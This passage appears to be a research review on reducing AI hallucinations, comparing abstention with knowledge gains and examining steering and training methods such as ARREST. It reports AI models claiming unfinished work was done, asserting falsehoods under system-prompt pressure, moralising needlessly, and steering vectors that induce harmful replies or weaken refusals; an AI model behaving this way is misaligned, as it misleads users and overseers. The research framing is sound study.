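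If the probe and the steering both worked on every held-out group, that would be strong evidence that the errors are one kind of thing. If they worked only among the three groups in which the model's parameters encode the answer, there would be at least two kinds, divided roughly where *HACK* divides them. If every group needed its own probe, the errors would have little in common inside the model.

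## What else changes when hallucination is turned down

A developer can reduce hallucinations without settling whether they are all one kind of thing, since a model that declines more questions will make fewer errors of most kinds. It is harder to know what else has changed. "Less hallucination" can mean only that the rate fell, that it fell selectively, without affecting correct answers, safety or general ability, or that the improvement also holds for wordings and tasks unlike those the developer used to produce it. There is plenty of evidence that the rate can fall, but much less that it can fall selectively or that the improvement carries over to new inputs.

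### Halving the errors by declining

Suppose that a model answers 100 factual questions, and compare it with two others that give half as many wrong answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| More cautious | 45 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 36% |
| Better informed | 70 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 67% |

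The cautious model has no more factual knowledge than the original. It declines 25 more questions, of which the original got 20 wrong and 5 right. Choosing these questions still requires a useful signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. A model that declined at random would have to drop half of its 90 answers to avoid 20 errors, and would lose 25 correct answers. Declining the 25 questions is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right one does good.

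The better-informed model looks worse than the cautious one by the measure in the last column. The better-informed model has answered the easier questions correctly, so only the harder ones remain in the comparison.

Readers can't distinguish these two models if a study reports only the fall from 40 wrong answers to 20, but they can if it also reports the number of right answers. Researchers can also distinguish them by making each model give its best guess on every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with two OpenAI models. The cautious model should then return to about 50 right answers.

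### Whether recent models know more or decline more

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall on 41 topics without web search. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, meaning its share of right answers was 57 percentage points higher than its share of wrong ones. A model could get this score with 60% right, 3% wrong and 37% declined, or with 76% right, 19% wrong and 5% declined. The score shows only that between 57% and 78.5% of the answers were right and at most 21.5% were wrong.

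Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars, so right and wrong answers must have increased by about the same amount. This comparison gives no evidence that Anthropic reduced errors by making the model more cautious.

Claude Fable 5, from the generation before, shows a similar pattern. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it ranked first among tested models for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but 15th on a measure of how well models avoid answering wrongly when they could decline. Greater knowledge also seems to explain an earlier gain. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of hard factual questions correctly,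 compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. Declining more often couldn't have produced that 19-point rise, although declining less often could explain some of it.

Anthropic's recent gains therefore seem to come mainly from knowledge. OpenAI reduced errors differently in 2025, when GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini but also slightly fewer right ones. Overall rankings don't show how a developer made its gains. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks that model, released in November 2026, first of 74, but the model's score of 65 combines AA-Omniscience with eight other tests.

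Other behaviour also changed between these models, and not all in the same direction. In simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files and earlier messages less often than previous Claude models, and it less often claimed to have finished work it hadn't. But Anthropic found it less honest than other recent Claude models on a test of honesty under pressure. For example, it more readily wrote that the moon landing was faked when system prompts called for it, even though its reasoning identified the claim as false and "low-harm".

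In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic similarly reports that hallucination "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but names discouraging or moralising ("wet blanket") responses as an exception. Successive models differ in too many ways for us to attribute one change to another. Changing the internal activity of a single model gives a cleaner comparison.

### ARREST

The group behind HalluShift built such an intervention, which they first described in Dasgupta's thesis. Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *ARREST*, argue that factual errors and unsafe replies both come from "representational misalignment". By this they mean a distribution shift between a model's ordinary hidden states and those of a better-behaved reference. Their method trains a small network to undo the shift:

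1. Collect the reference states. For facts, they come from the same model when its prompt includes the correct answer. For safety, they come from a chat version of the model that its developer trained with human feedback.
2. Train a probe at each layer to distinguish ordinary states from reference states, and choose the layer where the probe is most accurate.
3. Train a network called the generator, G, to turn each ordinary state h at that layer into something like its reference state ĥ. A second network, the discriminator D, tries to tell the generator's output from real reference states.
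4. Run the model with the generator in place, so that later layers receive the corrected state.

The generator minimises

E[log(1 − D(G(h)))] + λ · E‖G(h) − ĥ‖²

D(G(h)) is the probability the discriminator assigns to the corrected state being genuine, so the first term falls as the generator gets better at fooling it. The second term is the squared distance from the reference, and λ sets its weight. A very large λ makes the generator copy the reference, while a λ near zero could let it produce a convincing state unrelated to the question. "Adversarial" in the method's full name refers to this contest between two networks, not to adversarial examples. The networks have about 33 million parameters, which Dasgupta puts at roughly 0.4% of the language model's parameter count.

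Dasgupta and colleagues tested the factual version on three models and four question sets, scoring answers by their similarity to reference answers. These are the accuracies on two of the sets, with the best of five rival methods for comparison:

| Model and questions | Unaltered | Best rival | ARREST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 13.8% | 45.4% | 47.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, TriviaQA | 12.6% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
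| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 21.0% | 27.8% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 10.1% | 44.2% | 49.2% |
| Vicuna-7B, TruthfulQA | 24.1% | 34.6% | 40.4% |
| Vicuna-7B, TriviaQA | 15.0% | 29.3% | 35.6% |

ARREST beat all five methods it was compared with in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, though its lead on LLaMA-2 never exceeded 1.6 points.

The unaltered models score surprisingly low. Llama 3.1 8B got only 10% of TriviaQA right here, but the counts in *HACK* imply that it can answer roughly two-thirds of such questions when the prompt includes a few solved examples. The gap of 50 or more points probably reflects the form of the answers as well as their content. A model without chat training may follow a bare question with more questions or a long digression, which would lower its similarity score. The generator may therefore have taught the models to give a short, direct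 answer, which is useful but isn't a reduction in hallucination. Comparing ARREST with the chat versions of the same models would help settle this, but the factual tests didn't include them.

The accuracy figures also combine wrong answers with declined ones, so they can't show whether the method made the models more cautious.

### Soft refusals

For safety, Dasgupta and colleagues wanted what they call soft refusals, which explain or redirect instead of using a stock phrase such as "I'm unable to help with that". One version of the safety generator learns from harmful requests paired with either a refusal or a compliant opening such as "Sure, here's what I found". Training pulls the corrected state towards the refusal and away from the compliant reply until it is closer to the refusal by a set margin. The state doesn't have to match the refusal exactly, which leaves room for a reply that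 still engages with the request.

On one set of 100 malicious requests, this version raised LLaMA-2-7B's soft-refusal rate from 37% to 99%, compared with 40% for the chat model. It cut the attack success rate from 53% to 19%, compared with 0% for the chat model. ARREST's two figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of its replies counted as both a successful attack and a soft refusal. This can happen because attack success is measured by searching for stock refusal phrases, while a language model judges soft refusals. The 19% may overstate the harm, as Dasgupta and colleagues argue, but the overlap makes it hard to know how many replies were safe.

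They trained separate generators for facts and for safety, and tested each only on its own task. If factual errors and unsafe replies had a common cause, the factual generator should make a model somewhat safer, and the safety generator should make it somewhat more accurate. Running each generator on the other's test set would be an easy way to check this. It would also show whether a model that has learned soft refusals also uses them on harmless questions.

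Reducing hallucination may also reduce variety. The corrected hidden states were less spread out than both the original and the reference states. Dasgupta and colleagues associate this narrower spread with reliability, but a network that minimises squared distance tends to output the average of the plausible targets, so some narrowing would be likely whatever it learned. Steering towards factual answers made stories flatter in the creativity study, so it would be worth measuring whether ARREST does too.

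### Checking the answers that should not change

When Cavus and colleagues switched off hallucination neurons, the main effect was a small fall in accuracy, which they could see only because they counted correct answers. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, went further and chose an intervention only if it preserved other behaviour.

The researchers studied models that take both pictures and text. To induce hallucinations, they told a model to describe pictures exhaustively, make "bold inferences" about anything unclear and never admit ignorance. Forty volunteers then had 15 seconds to find the wrong word in each short description. An error was obvious if at least four of five volunteers found it, and elusive if no more than two did, or if three did but typically needed more than 12 seconds. The final set had 351 descriptions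 with obvious errors, 219 with elusive ones and 689 with none.

The models' task was to judge whether a description matched its picture by answering "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". For each kind of error, Pang and colleagues computed a mean shift r between the hidden states for false descriptions and those for accurate ones. They then removed part of it from each hidden state x:

x′ = x − α r̂(r̂ · x)

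Here r̂ is r scaled to a length of one, and r̂ · x measures how far x extends in that direction. Setting α = 1 removes that component entirely, and α = 0.8 leaves a fifth of it. The researchers computed r at many layers and token positions and rejected candidates that substantially changed the model's judgments of accurate descriptions.

These are the changes, in percentage points of probability, from removing the direction for obvious errors:

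| Model | Wrong judgments of obvious errors | Correct judgments of obvious errors | "Uncertain" about obvious errors | Correct judgments of accurate descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −32.1 | +5.8 | +26.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −8.1 | +9.1 | −1.1 | +5.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | −35.3 | +32.8 | +2.5 | +1.4 |

Wrong judgments fell by similar amounts in LLaVA and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. About four-fifths of the fall in Qwen2.5-VL-3B came from judgments changing to "Uncertain", whereas over nine-tenths of the fall in LLaVA came from judgments becoming correct. The two results would look equally good if Pang and colleagues had reported only the hallucination rate.

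The last column matters just as much. The correct judgment of a false description is always "No", so an intervention that simply made a model answer "No" more often would seem to reduce hallucination, but it would also make the model reject accurate descriptions. That didn't happen here, although the direction for elusive errors did lower correct judgments of accurate descriptions by 1.8 to 3.7 points in all three models.

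General ability changed little. Across six combinations of model and direction, scores on two standard tests of picture understanding changed by between −2.2 and +0.4 points. Pang and colleagues tried much stronger interventions in one model, and its accuracy collapsed.

This is good but narrow evidence for selective control. The models judged short descriptions rather than writing them, so the study doesn't show that their own descriptions would contain fewer errors. The test items also came from the same collection as the training items, with about 88 obvious errors and 55 elusive ones.

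The two directions were less selective between kinds of error than the study's title suggests. In each model, at the strengths Pang and colleagues selected, one direction reduced both obvious and elusive errors more than the other did. The more effective direction was the obvious-error one in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA, and the elusive-error one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Pang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that each direction works best on its own kind of error.

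### What a steering vector brings with it

Any direction computed from two averages, including a persona vector, can carry differences the experimenter didn't intend. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. The researchers wanted to know whether steering alone could have the same effect.

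Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code and recorded its hidden states on 6,000 programming requests. They subtracted the original model's hidden states on the same requests and averaged the differences to get a vector. They then added three times this vector to the original model's hidden states while it ran. Without the vector, the original model almost never gave coherent, harmful replies to the harmful requests in two safety tests. With it, the model gave such replies in all 16 categories of request, although the vector came only from prompts about programming. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful replies.

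As the steering got stronger, measured harm first rose, then fell because the model's text was breaking down. Hallucination scores can fall for the same reason. This may have happened when Tang and colleagues subtracted a persona vector from a Llama model and its answers became less coherent.

Cao and colleagues took their vectors from models that had learned to do harm, so their results don't show that steering against hallucination makes a model dangerous. But they cite a study in which vectors meant to stop needless refusals or enforce an output format made models easier to jailbreak. They also cite Korznikov and colleagues (2025), who found that even random vectors could weaken refusals of harmful requests. A safety test of a hallucination vector therefore also needs random vectors as a control.

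In more direct evidence on hallucination, Tang and colleagues found that preventative steering changed refusals of harmful requests more than it changed hallucination. A developer who tested the model only on an exam such as MMLU would have missed this side effect.

### Training a model to be cautious on new questions

Training can also change how often a model hallucinates. Kang and colleagues' models learned to guess or to abstain on unfamiliar questions depending on which paid better. A finer-grained reward asks the model to state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with its answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward could be

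c − (c − q)²

When the chance of being right is 70%, a stated confidence of 0.7 scores 0.49 on average. Stating 1 scores 0.40 and stating 0.5 scores 0.45, so the honest confidence scores highest. The first c is essential because, without it, a model could get the maximum score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

Such a reward encourages both knowledge and honesty, but a model that lacks a fact can improve only the accuracy of its stated confidence. Someone still has to choose the confidence level below which the model declines to answer, and that choice again trades errors against lost answers. Confidence that is accurate on average can also be wrong for one kind of question. A model may be overconfident about common myths and underconfident about arithmetic, and the two errors can cancel out in the average.

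Whether the effects of training carry over to new inputs depends on how those inputs differ from the training examples. Agarwal and colleagues trained on perturbed sentences, and the gains were mostly limited to similar perturbations. Kang and colleagues' models did abstain on new trivia questions, so what they learned wasn't tied to particular questions. Cheang and colleagues used errors from ignorance to teach Llama to refuse, but the refusals did not extend to errors that resembled correct recall.

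Rewordings are a harder test. A developer could train a model on questions reworded by SECA, then attack it with REALISTA, which searches for rewordings differently. The developer would need to count right, wrong and declined answers separately, before and after training, because counting only false answers would make a model look robust even if it declined questions it could have answered. Sharma and colleagues found that many rewordings made models decline even when the passage contained the answer, and a model trained to be cautious could well do this more often.
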